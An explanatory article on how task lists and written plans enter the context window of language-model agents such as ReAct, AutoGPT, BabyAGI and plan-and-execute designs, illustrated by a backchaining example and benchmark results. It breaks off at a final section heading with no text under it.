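# Task lists and plans in the context window of language-model agents

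## What a written plan does in an agent, and what backchaining is

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by calling a large language model repeatedly. The model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. An ordinary program around it acts on the model's output, for example by running a command or searching the web, and then calls the model again with the result. Many agents also work from a written plan, which is text setting out steps or intermediate aims that the program includes in the model's input at each call. The plan is usually a task list or to-do list. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs that drew wide attention in 2023, used plans of this kind, and coding agents in 2026 still keep to-do lists.

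When such an agent completes a long task in a workable order, the model may have planned it. But the agent also has a written plan, and most of the credit could belong to whoever or whatever wrote it. To tell, one has to know what goes into each call to the model and what is kept from one call to the next.

### One model call

A model call takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and, for many models, images) and produces more tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again until the output ends. The call doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The output therefore depends on the weights, the input, and some randomness in how the software picks tokens.

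The context window is the text a model can read while it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the text the model trained on, and counts the model's own response as part of it. For current Claude models the window holds up to a million tokens, and the standing instructions, earlier messages, tool descriptions and tool results must all fit within it.

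The model keeps no record of the previous call. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless by default, so a developer sends the whole conversation with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". A chatbot seems to remember mostly because a program resends the transcript.

Both companies can keep the conversation on their own servers so that the developer sends only the new message, but the model still works from the stored text. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in such a chain as input. Providers also cache some of the network's intermediate numbers to save computation. Without the cache, the model would compute those numbers again from the same text. Anthropic notes that cached text takes up as much of the context window as uncached text.

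Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer. This reasoning consists of tokens like any other output, but the developer often can't read it. Anthropic leaves the reasoning field empty unless the developer requests a summary, and OpenAI returns encrypted items that the developer can send back unread. On recent Claude models, earlier reasoning stays in the context window by default, while on older ones Anthropic strips it out of the history. An agent that resumes a task may or may not still have its earlier reasoning, depending on the model version and the settings.

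The context window also contains no reliable mark of who wrote what. Anthropic notes that earlier messages in the model's own voice "don't have to come from Claude"; the developer can write them. The same string of tokens can be a plan written by a person, by another model, or by the same model an hour ago.

### How a scaffold turns calls into an agent

The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model. It is also commonly called a harness, the term that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses. The scaffold puts the objective (the final outcome that the agent is to bring about), the instructions and a list of available tools into the context window and calls the model. The model's output contains a request for an action in an agreed format. The scaffold carries out the action, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. It stops when the output signals completion or when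 it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* summarizes this as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write one round of the loop as

$$r_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \sim P_{LM}(\cdot \mid c, h_t)$$

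Here $r_{t+1}$ is the next piece of reasoning (they call it a thought) and $a_{t+1}$ is the next action. The model draws both from its probability distribution, given everything to the right of the bar. The context $c$ consists of general instructions and a description of the task. The history $h_t$ holds all the thoughts, actions and observations so far. Executing $a_{t+1}$ yields the next observation, which is added to the history. The history at the end is called the trajectory.

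A written plan has to be to the right of that bar at the moment of the call. It is part of $c$ if a person or a separate planning call supplied it, and part of $h_t$ if the model wrote it in an earlier round. Scaffolds don't always pass on the full history. When the window fills up, they may replace old rounds with a summary. The system in Anthropic's account keeps a complete log outside the window, and the scaffold selects and reshapes what the model gets from it. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before". A to-do list in a file can't affect such a session until the scaffold, or a tool call by the model, copies the file's text back into the window.

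### Backchaining and the five-day report

Suppose an agent has to deliver a report in five days. The report needs data, and getting access to the data takes three days once somebody requests it. The analysis takes one day and the writing takes another. Sending the request takes a few minutes.

Backchaining means starting from the desired outcome, asking what must be true just before it, and repeating the question until the answer is something the agent can do now. Suppose a report must be finished by the end of day five. Writing it takes day five, so the analysis must be complete by the end of day four, which requires having the data by the end of day three. Approval takes three days, so the agent must send the request first thing on day one, which it can do now. Completing the analysis by the end of day four and having the data by the end of day three are subgoals, intermediate outcomes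 that the agent pursues because they lead to the objective.

Classical artificial intelligence has an exact version. artint.info's *Regression Planning*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook, treats it as a search through a graph whose nodes are subgoals. The search begins at the objective. From a subgoal $g$, it considers each action that could come last before $g$ holds, and moves to a new subgoal:

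$$g' = \text{preconditions}(act) \cup (g \setminus \text{effects}(act))$$

In words, everything the action requires must be true just before it, and so must every part of $g$ that the action doesn't achieve. The action must achieve some part of $g$ without undoing another part or requiring contradictory things. The search ends at a subgoal that is already true in the starting situation.

The second condition often determines the order. In one of the textbook's examples, the goal is for a robot to be holding coffee and for a man called Sam to no longer want any. Handing Sam a cup leaves the robot with none, so the delivery can't be the last action, and the robot must pick up its own coffee afterwards. The textbook version doesn't track time, but this report can easily add it by giving each subgoal a deadline and, for each action, moving the deadline earlier by the time the action takes.

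An agent that doesn't do this starts with a locally sensible action, one that fits the current situation and text, without working out its later consequences. If the task is to write a report, an outline looks like the natural first step, so the agent spends the first day on it.

| Day | Request first | Outline first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request goes out; approval pending | Outline |
| 2 | Approval pending | Request goes out; approval pending |
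| 3 | Data arrive by evening | Approval pending |
| 4 | Analysis | Data arrive by evening |
| 5 | Writing; report delivered on time | Analysis |
| 6 | | Writing; report a day late |

Outlining is reasonable once the request is out, because the agent then has three idle days in which it could write an outline without delaying anything. If the agent outlines before sending the request, nothing visible on day one marks this as a mistake, and by the time something does, the day is lost. A backward search never has this problem because it considers only actions that achieve some part of a subgoal in the chain, and outlining achieves none, assuming that writing takes one day with or without an outline.

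If the same agent's context window contains a list that starts with "1. Request data access", the agent sends the request on day one and delivers on time. It needs no new ability to do this. When nothing on a numbered list is crossed off, the locally sensible action is to do item one. The agent doesn't have to add three, one and one at that moment, because whoever ordered the items has already done so.

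Following the list still takes competence that is easy to underrate. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, distinguished a plan that works like a computer program, which a dumb interpreter executes line by line, from a plan that works like instructions between people, which the user draws on in "continually redeciding what to do". They gave three people who didn't know the area a single sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. The directions left out a detour around a fence and the fact that one of the streets had no sign at the crossing, but all three people got there. "Request data access" similarly leaves out which data to request, from whom, and through which form. The model fills in these details, which the scaffold could not do because it is a dumb interpreter. Good execution is therefore weak evidence of planning, since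 a system can be excellent at working out what the first item means in its current situation without having worked out why that item comes first.

Backchaining isn't the only way to get the order right. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts backward reasoning, which breaks a problem into sub-problems until existing knowledge can solve them, with forward reasoning, which draws conclusions from what is known until it reaches the answer. A forward reasoner could work out that one first step ends on day five and the other on day six, and pick the better. This is easy with two candidates, but ten options at each of five steps give 100,000 sequences to try. Because of this growth, the survey favours working backwards when there is a specific problem to solve. But backward search can reach a subgoal that is impossible to achieve, and according to artint.info,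 this is often hard to detect from the definitions of the actions. So an agent that sends the request first may have reasoned backward, reasoned forward, or not reasoned about the order at all.

### Five places the order could come from

People noticed long ago that identical behaviour can have different causes. Agre and Chapman built a program, Pengi, that played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Sometimes no cube is in line with the bee, and the penguin must first kick one cube so that it stops against another, then walk round and kick it again. A planning system would compute four steps in advance and make the final kick because step four is next. Pengi stored no plan and made the kick because its visual routines detected, at that moment, a cube lined up with a bee. Someone watching the screen could not have told the two systems apart. Pengi was only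 partly finished and regularly did silly things, but one case is enough to show that the same behaviour can arise with or without a plan.

For the report that arrives on time, the backward reasoning (or whatever did its job) could have happened in any of five places.

1. A person did it. Someone who knows how slow the data office is typed the list, or fixed the order in the scaffold's code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls systems of the latter kind workflows, and keeps the word "agents" for systems in which the model directs the process.
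2. An earlier model call did it. A planner, the call that writes or revises the plan, turned the objective into a list, and an executor, the call that carries out one step, found the list in its window. Anthropic has described a real system like this, in which an "initializer agent" broke a product specification into a task list and a coding agent then built the features one at a time.
3. The acting call did it in reasoning text. Before emitting the request, the model wrote something like "writing needs the analysis, the analysis needs the data, approval takes three days, so the request goes out today".
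4. The model did it internally at the moment of acting. No such text exists anywhere, but somewhere in the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token) there was a representation of the later steps, and this shaped the choice. The name for this is latent planning.
5. Nothing did it on this occasion, because the model had learned a routine. Its training data contain plenty of projects in which people ask for data early, so the request is simply how a project of this sort begins. Many people once worked out why. The model reproduces the habit.

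If the order came from an earlier call, mostly the same question arises about that call. The planner may have reasoned in text, computed the order internally, or reproduced a stock project plan. Sources can also combine, as when a person might write "get the data early" and the model might work out how early.

Small changes to the example can distinguish the five, at least in principle. One change is to delete the list. If the agent then starts with the outline, the order came from the list, and the list's author, human or machine, did the planning. If the agent still sends the request first, the list was redundant. Another change is to stop the model from writing any reasoning. If the agent still takes the right first step, the written reasoning may have only explained a choice the network had already made.

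To tell latent planning from a learned routine, we have to change the facts instead. Suppose data access is instant, but the analysis needs a slot on a shared computer that takes three days to book. An agent that works backwards from the report would now book the slot first. An agent following a routine would get its data within a minute, spend the day browsing it, and discover on day two that the report will be late. The test isn't conclusive, because a broad enough habit ("apply early for anything that needs approval") would also pass it, and it's not obvious where a very general habit ends and reasoning starts. Even if no system could solve long and unfamiliar problems without representing the desired outcome somewhere, that wouldn't settle this case, because a report with a slow data office is a very familiar problem.

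## ReAct and AutoGPT: one model call that rereads the goal at each step

The simplest agents have no separate planner. At each step, they use the same kind of model call to read the objective, work out what to do and output the next action. ReAct, a 2022 method whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting", is the best-known design of this kind, and Gupta and colleagues still called it the predominant approach in 2025. AutoGPT, released in March 2023, applied a similar loop to goals as open-ended as running a business.

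### The ReAct loop

Take an agent that only acts. At step $t$ it has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is the record of observations and actions so far. It chooses the next action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of commands that its environment accepts, such as "go to cabinet 1". Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, enlarged that set:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

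Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so the agent may also output any piece of text. Such an output is a thought. It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation, so all it changes is the context:

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (c_t, \hat{a}_t, o_{t+1}) & \text{if } \hat{a}_t \in \mathcal{A} \\ (c_t, \hat{a}_t) & \text{if } \hat{a}_t \in \mathcal{L} \end{cases}$$

As a program, the loop looks like this:

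1. Put the instructions, a few worked examples and the task into the context window.
2. Call the model, which writes either a thought or an action.
3. After a thought, append it to the context and go back to step 2.
4. After an action, carry it out, append the action and the resulting observation, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when an action ends the task or the agent reaches a limit on steps.

A thought can still affect what the agent does, because later calls read it. Suppose the agent has searched six cabinets and found a pepper shaker in the seventh. If the model then writes "I have the pepper shaker, now I need to put it in the drawer", the next call can act on that line instead of inferring from the whole record what is done and what comes next. Some thoughts are plans that list the steps ahead, but the loop doesn't require a plan, and the scaffold handles a list of steps the same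 way as any other thought.

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues did not fine-tune the model, Google's PaLM-540B. It followed the format of the worked examples in its prompt, in which people had solved tasks and typed their thoughts between actions. In the question-answering examples, a thought came before every action. For longer tasks, the thoughts were sparse, and the researchers left their timing to the model.

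One of the test environments was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. It has six types of task, such as heating food or examining an object under a lamp, and a task can take an expert more than 50 steps. For each type, Yao and colleagues added written thoughts to three solved games to break down the goal, track finished subgoals, pick the next one, or guess where an object might be. They made six prompts per type, each with two of the three games, and ran them on 134 new games. For comparison, they used the same prompts with the thoughts deleted.

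The best prompts with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games and the best without in 45%. Both figures are inflated because they are the best of six runs, chosen after the fact. The worst run with thoughts still reached 48%, which is more convincing evidence that thoughts helped. An older system trained on 100,000 expert games per task type succeeded in 37%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, the agent had to buy something that met every requirement in an instruction. It succeeded in 40.0% of 500 attempts with thoughts and 30.1% without, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

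It's harder to say which thoughts improved the results. When Yao and colleagues restricted the thoughts in the ALFWorld examples to the current goal and subgoal, the best result fell to 53%. The restriction removed both the thoughts about what to do next and the guesses about where objects are, so the drop can't be attributed to ordering alone. On tasks with two objects to put away, which require the agent to keep track of the most, the best prompts scored 41% with or without thoughts. There is more direct evidence that the text steers the actions, though only from one game. The agent was failing until a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and then it succeeded.

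### How much the worked examples contributed

In the original ALFWorld experiments, both worked examples always came from the same task type as the new game. An agent that had to heat an egg could read two complete records of heating tasks, with every step in order. The prompt might therefore have already contained much of the planning.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this by altering the examples and leaving the rest of the setup alone. Some of their results on ALFWorld, as percentages of games won:

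| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced with empty phrases | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
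| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The last row shows the main finding. Every model almost always failed when neither example matched the task, even though all the task types share one environment and most of their actions. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the examples rather than reasoning about the task.

Unfamiliar commands may explain part of this drop. The ReAct prompt introduces the game in one sentence, so a model that has never seen the command for heating something may not know how to phrase it. But this can't be the full explanation, because the Claude model got extra instructions on how to write commands and still fell to 6.6%. A cleaner test gave the model examples of putting one object somewhere, then asked it to put two objects there. The second task only repeats the same routine with the same commands, but the success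 rate of GPT-3.5 Instruct dropped from 52% to 9%.

In the second row, all the thoughts come at the start of the examples, so the agent writes its plan once and then acts. The three OpenAI models did 17 to 20 points better that way. An early plan doesn't become outdated in this household because nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a journal version, added the comparison with no thoughts. This reversed the original result for two of the four models. The reversal was largest for GPT-4, which won 70% of games without thoughts and 26.7% with them. The thoughts could be quite bad. In one failed game, the agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It noted that the first shelf was empty, so it needed to find another one, and then that the second shelf had a mug on it, so it needed an empty one.

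The content of the thoughts did matter for Claude 3 Opus, however. It was one of the two models that gained from thoughts, winning 56.6% of games with them and 43.3% without, and its score fell to 30% when empty phrases replaced them. Some of the scores also measure something other than planning. GPT-4o won no ALFWorld games under any prompt because it wrapped its commands in explanations that the game couldn't read, so its score doesn't show whether it could work out how to put a pencil on a shelf. Similar problems may explain some of the other low scores. On WebShop, no model got above single digits with any version of the prompt, so those results can't distinguish between the methods.

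Much of the order in the original ReAct agents' work probably came from the people who solved the example tasks. Later models depend less on such examples, though similar ones still help. Gupta and colleagues tested agents on AppWorld, where a task might involve email, payments and shopping across nine simulated apps. Compared with giving the agent no example, showing it a solution to the most similar known task raised its success rate by 29 points, and showing it one fixed, hand-written example raised it by 13. Even without an example, the agent had some ability to do the tasks, unlike the older models given mismatched examples. Agents now typically get descriptions of their tools instead of worked examples, and many models have learned in training to reason before they act. The two critical papers did not test these reasoning models.

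### AutoGPT's prompt and what survives each call

AutoGPT had already dropped the worked examples. Tebbs (2023), in *AutoGPT's Prompt*, printed the complete prompt of a run on 18 April 2023. It opens with a name, Entrepreneur-GPT, and a role, developing and running businesses autonomously. It then lists three numbered goals (the program accepted up to five): increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. The rest of the prompt contains constraints, resources, advice such as using as few steps as possible, and 19 commands for things like searching the web, writing files, running code, starting another agent and doing nothing.

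A user could write the goals or have a model write them. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes a set-up step in which GPT-4 turned a short request, such as one for a vegan chocolate recipe, into a name, a description and five goals. This small planning call runs once, before the loop starts.

At each round the model had to fill in a form with two parts. The first part had fields for a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, some self-criticism, and a summary to speak to the user. The second part held one command. The order of the fields mattered because the model wrote from left to right. The plan and the criticism were already in its context window when it wrote the command, so both could influence the choice. The criticism came after the plan, so it could not change the plan in the same reply.

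The early code of Auto-GPT, as the project then spelled its name, rebuilds the input from scratch before every call:

| Text | Who or what writes it | At the next call |
|---|---|---|
| Name, role, goals, rules, commands | User or set-up call; developers | The program sends all of it again |
| Date and time | The program | The program updates it |
| Up to ten memories of past events | The model and the program, earlier in the run | The program picks those most relevant to the last nine messages |
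| Recent replies and results | The model and the program | The program adds the newest first, until space runs out |
| The plan | The model, inside its reply | The old one remains only if that reply still fits; the model writes a new one |

So the goals are always in the context, but the plan is a passage in an old message and could soon drop out. The code reserves 1,000 tokens for the reply and allows up to 2,500 for the instructions, the date and the memories. With a window of about 4,000 tokens, typical of GPT-3.5 at the time, that could leave as little as 500 for the recent history, or perhaps two replies. The memory store could bring back an older plan, but only if that plan resembled what the agent was doing now.

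Nothing enforces the plan while it lasts, either. LangChain, a library for building programs on top of language models, has its own version of the AutoGPT loop. A parser extracts the command's name and arguments from the model's reply, and the program runs the command and stores the reply with the result. The program doesn't track the current step or compare the command with the plan. If the model wrote a plan to request the data and then issued a command to search for fonts, the program would run the search.

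### The five-day report in both loops

Now suppose the agent with the five-day report doesn't know about the data office's three-day delay, but can look it up on the office's web page.

In the ReAct loop, the first thought might work one step back from the report to the data it needs, and conclude that the agent should check how to get them. The next action fetches the page, and the observation puts the three days into the context. A second thought can then work back from the deadline to sending the request today. If these steps happen, a reader can see them in the trajectory. But the first thought could also be "I'll begin with an outline", and the loop would continue in the same way. The agent would then follow its own text and deliver the report late, and it might not open the data office's page until day two.

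The model could also copy the right order of steps from a worked example in the ReAct prompt that starts with a request for data. Or it could request the data immediately without writing a thought, in which case it would be unclear whether it had planned internally or followed a habit.

AutoGPT adds two places for backchaining, the set-up call and the plan field. If the set-up call makes "request access to the data" the first of five goals, the loop is in the same position as an agent with a ready-made task list. If the only goal is to deliver the report on time, the model might use the plan field to plan to request the data, outline while waiting, analyse on day four and write on day five. It would then output the request as its command.

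The trouble starts after that, because the program keeps prompting the model for a next command. At one call a minute, a three-day wait is 4,320 calls. "Do nothing" is on the list of commands, but another web search will often look more useful. The results fill the window, and the plan from day one drops out within a few calls. When the data arrive, the model has the objective and today's date, and it can work out again that the analysis must start now. It may well succeed, since the remaining chain is short, but it has to repeat the reasoning because the scaffold didn't save the answer.

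### Repeated actions, endless research and lost subgoals

ReAct agents already tended to repeat themselves. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by hand on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Reasoning errors, which include getting stuck in a loop, made up 47% of the failures with ReAct and 16% with reasoning alone. They suspected that the loops came from always picking the most probable token. This would make sense, because if a command fails and returns nothing useful, the next context is almost the same as the last one, so the most probable output is likely to be the same.

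Something similar could happen even without the loop. A forum user, pradipsolanki595, reported in *While puting AutoGPT's Master prompt in ChatGPT response generation goes infinitely* that pasting the prompt into ChatGPT produced the same search for tennis strings again and again. The plan field contained only the placeholder words from the template. Each search command was valid, so a scaffold that reads only the command would have accepted it.

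In September 2023 the developers of Auto-GPT opened an issue on the project's page about what makes such an agent perform or fail. The issue describes conditions that would produce loops and endless research, though it doesn't mention either by name. Agents quite often didn't notice that an action had failed, and carried on as if it had worked. They could also alter or expand the task along the way, and the history of a run could outgrow the context window.

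The prompt can easily lead to endless research. A goal such as increasing net worth is never complete. The run ends when the model issues the "task complete" command or the user steps in, and Auto-GPT's main loop enforces a maximum number of rounds only if the user has set one for unattended running. Another search is nearly always a sensible next step, because more information has no obvious downside. To stop searching, the model has to compare what it knows with what the next stage needs, but the loop doesn't make it do so.

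Agents lose subgoals mostly because of how the program stores them. It resends the objective with every call but not the subgoals, so an agent can keep working towards the right outcome after the reason for its current step has dropped out of the context window. A bigger window delays this, but the plan is still one old message among many, and the model can contradict it in the next reply.

The issue also mentions the alternative of splitting each round into several smaller prompts for planning, executing and evaluating. This uses far more tokens and, according to the developers, helps mostly on complex tasks. In a comment on the issue, a contributor described an experiment with a command that repeatedly split a plan into a to-do list of very small steps. Each step was meant to fit into the context window, so that a separate agent could carry it out knowing little or nothing about the other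 steps.

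## BabyAGI and plan-and-execute: separate calls that write the list and carry it out

AutoGPT's plan gets lost because it is only a passage in an old message. BabyAGI, another program from March 2023, keeps its task list in a variable, so search results can't push it out of the context window. It uses three separate model calls to carry out a task, add tasks to the list, and put the list in order. In later designs, a planner writes the whole list before any task is carried out, and the program then needs some way to change the list when a step turns out to be missing or impossible.

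### BabyAGI's three prompts

Yohei Nakajima, the venture capitalist who wrote BabyAGI, described how it began in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*. People were using ChatGPT as a startup co-founder and, as far as he could see, just doing what it told them, so he tried removing the person. He modelled the program on his own working day, in which he starts at the top of his task list, adds tasks as they come up, and occasionally reorders the list. The program took 105 lines of code, which he described as "three prompts looped around a while true loop". A friend came up with the name, a play on artificial general intelligence. According to Fortune (2023), Nakajima realised only then that his automated founder would work better as an agent for tasks in general.

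LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* contains a version of the program with all three prompts.

| Call | What the program puts into the prompt | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Objective; names of up to five earlier tasks; the current task | A result, as text |
| Task creation | Objective; the last result; the task that led to it; names of the unfinished tasks | New tasks |
| Prioritisation | Objective; names of all unfinished tasks, new ones included | The whole list, renumbered |

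In each round, the program does the following:

1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Make the execution call and store the result in a database.
3. Make the task-creation call and append the new tasks to the list.
4. Make the prioritisation call and replace the list with its output.

The list starts with a single task, "Make a todo list". The execution call therefore writes the first real plan, and the task-creation call receives that plan as the result of a finished task. The one firm rule in the code is that the agent always does the first item next.

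Little information passes between the calls. The database stores full results, but the program retrieves only the names of the tasks, so each result appears in just one later prompt, that of the task-creation call right after it. In a sample run in LangChain's guide, the objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco. The execution call had no tools, so the model made up a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees. One round later it made up a range of 60 to 70, and its prompt did not include the earlier forecast.

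The list in that run also grew from five tasks to nine after the agent had finished one. The new tasks included researching historical weather patterns and comparing them with the forecast. These follow naturally from looking up a temperature but weren't needed for the report, and the task of writing it moved from third place to eighth. The prioritisation call did fix one mistake in the earlier list, which had the agent checking the current weather after writing the report.

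Each round removes one task from the list, so the list shrinks only if the task-creation call adds fewer than one task per round on average. The prioritisation prompt tells the model not to remove any tasks. The program never tests whether the agent has met the objective, and it stops only if the user has set a maximum number of rounds.

### Three rounds of the five-day report

Suppose BabyAGI gets the objective of delivering the report by the end of day five, and its execution call can browse the web and send email. As before, the data office's three-day delay is on the office's web page. A run could start like this:

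In round 1, the task is to make a to-do list. The model writes a generic project plan: outline the report, get the data, analyse them, and write it up. The task-creation call copies these items onto the list, and the prioritisation call keeps them in that order.

In **round 2**, the agent outlines the report, which takes up day one. The outline has a section on regional differences, so the task-creation call adds "Find a map of the regions" and "Choose a chart style". The prioritisation call moves "Get the data" to the top because most of the other tasks depend on it.

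In round 3, on day two, the execution call opens the office's page and reports that access takes three days. The task-creation call takes in this result and adds "Request data access". The prioritisation call then sorts the list without that result in its prompt. If the new task's name mentions the delay, the model has a clear reason to put it first. Otherwise it has only the general idea that data come early in a project. Even if the request goes out at once, the report will be a day late.

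None of the three prompts contains the date, either, so the model can't compare the delay with the deadline unless a task name includes the day. The order depended mostly on what the model wrote in round one, when it had no information about the data office. With a better first list, the same program would have delivered on time.

The task-creation step can be written as

$$N_k \sim P_{LM}(\cdot \mid G, r_k, t_k, L_k)$$

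where $G$ is the objective, $t_k$ the task just finished, $r_k$ its result, $L_k$ the unfinished tasks and $N_k$ the new ones. Backchaining would start from $G$, or from a task in $L_k$, and look for whatever must be true before it. The result $r_k$ would matter mainly for checking which of those conditions already hold. BabyAGI's prompt tells the model to create tasks "based on the result", so the list tends to branch out from whatever happened last. The objective is also in the prompt, and a capable model may well use it to reason backwards. The program doesn't require this, though, and it has no way of noticing when it hasn't happened.

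One of Nakajima's early tests suggests that tasks can come from what the model associates with an objective rather than from what the objective requires. He told the agent to make as many paper clips as possible, and it began by drawing up safety protocols. The request resembles a famous thought experiment about an AI that wrecks the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, and the model had probably learned to associate paper clips with AI safety.

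According to E2B, a company that makes tools for agents, Nakajima's later BabyCatAGI runs the task-creation call only once and then loops through the tasks. Each task can also list the earlier tasks it depends on, so that the program can pass on their results. These changes fix the two main problems in the weather run, the growing list and the missing results, but the first list has to be right because the program creates it only once.

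### Planning once, before acting

An early way to get a complete plan first was to change one sentence in a prompt. At the time, people often added "Let's think step by step" to maths problems. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked 100 answers that GPT-3 gave to school maths problems with this prompt, and found that 12 were wrong because the model had skipped a step. They replaced the sentence with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. It reached 76.7% when they also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and take care with the calculations, so more than half of the gain came with these extra instructions. But the plan also helped, because extracting the numbers without making a plan did worse than the original sentence.

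In Plan-and-Solve, the same call writes the plan and the solution. Everything the model considered while planning is still in its context window when it works on the steps, and nothing in a maths problem changes along the way. Plan-and-execute agents give up both advantages. A planner writes all the steps, and the scaffold passes them to an executor one at a time:

$$p = (s_1, \ldots, s_n) \sim P_{LM}(\cdot \mid G), \qquad a_t \sim P_{LM}(\cdot \mid s_i, h_t^{(i)})$$

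Here $s_i$ is the current step and $h_t^{(i)}$ is the record of the work on it so far. The executor's input is short, and the executor can't start working on another part of the task. But the plan $p$ depends only on the objective, so it can't reflect anything the agent discovers later.

Some scaffolds add a replanner, a call that gets the objective, the old plan and the results so far, and rewrites the remaining steps. BabyAGI's task-creation and prioritisation calls together do roughly this after every task. A replanner might not fix the plan for the five-day report. If the original plan starts with an outline, the replanner first runs at the end of day one, when the only result is a good outline that gives no sign of a problem. Letting the planner look up the data office before it writes the plan would help more.

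Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, tested whether a fixed plan helps. They used GPT-3.5 and gave every method the same executor, which worked in the style of ReAct. TextCraft is a text game of their own, in which the agent crafts items from the video game Minecraft. These are the success rates in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
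| Plan-and-execute | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

The fixed plan made no difference in the household game, nearly halved the success rate in the online shop, and helped in the crafting game. Prasad and colleagues blame its rigidity, because the whole task fails if the executor can't do one step. If an executor completes each step 80% of the time, a four-step plan succeeds 41% of the time, assuming failures are independent and the executor can't recover from them.

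### Splitting a task when the executor gets stuck

ADaPT, short for as-needed decomposition and planning, calls the planner only after a failure. The executor first tries the whole task and ends by writing either "task completed" or "task failed". If the task failed, the planner splits it into a few steps, typically three to five, and joins them with AND or OR. Steps joined with AND must all succeed in order. Only one step joined with OR has to succeed, which suits a search such as "find a mug on the countertop OR find a mug in the cabinet". The program then treats each step as a new task and repeats the procedure, down to a maximum depth.

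In TextCraft, this comes close to backchaining. To craft a beehive, the agent needs planks and honeycomb, which it may also have to craft. An item's ingredients are its preconditions, so splitting a failed crafting task by ingredient is the same as going one step back from the goal. The planner splits one item at a time, and the recursive code repeats the split for each ingredient the executor can't make. For items with two levels of recipes, the success rate rose from 26.9% with ReAct to 78.2%. With three levels, it rose from 1.8% to 38.7%.

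Extra attempts alone don't explain these gains. ReAct reached only 47.8% on ALFWorld when it could retry the whole task, with a similar number of model calls. The planner and executor can also be different models. LLaMA-2-70B, an open model, solved 20.4% of the ALFWorld development tasks alone and 43.3% with GPT-3.5 as its planner. But the version without a planner also couldn't split tasks, so the improvement may come from GPT-3.5, from splitting tasks, or from both.

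ADaPT depends on the executor noticing its failures. The executor judged its own success quite accurately in these games, where an impossible command gets an immediate error message. In the five-day report, starting with an outline would produce no error message, so the executor would carry on until the deadline had passed and splitting the task could no longer help. Decomposition on failure works best when the agent can recover from the failure.

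Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, let the model split a task before it has failed. ReAct had added thoughts to the set of possible actions, and they added a third option:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L} \cup \mathcal{E}, \qquad \mathcal{E} = \mathcal{F} \times \mathcal{L}$$

An element of $\mathcal{E}$ is a list of subgoals together with a rule from $\mathcal{F}$ for running them. "Sequence" stops at the first failure, "fallback" stops at the first success, and "parallel" runs every subgoal (one after another, despite its name) and takes a majority vote. Each subgoal gets its own agent, which can act, think or split its subgoal further, so the agents form a tree. Each agent works from its own subgoal and history and doesn't have to read the other agents'.

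Choi and colleagues tested this on 100 household tasks that involved several rooms. With the 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 2.5, the tree completed 61% of them and ReAct 31%. Both could look up where they had last seen an object and retrieve examples of similar past work. Without these two aids, the tree completed 31% and ReAct 13%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, also without the aids, the tree completed 2% and ReAct 7%, and the tree caught up only once it could retrieve suitable examples. A model apparently needs some skill to benefit from the structure.

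One task was to put a cooked potato slice in the fridge. The ReAct agent sliced the potato and put it in raw. In ReAcTree, the top agent first wrote four subgoals in order, the third of which was to cook the potato, and the program wouldn't start the fourth until the agent for the third reported success. The code enforces whatever order the model chooses, even a bad one, and ReAcTree can't revise subgoals that turn out to be wrong. However, of 39 failed tasks, Choi and colleagues attributed only 4 to missing or wrong subgoals, and 13 to poor searching.

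### Code that looks for the missing precondition

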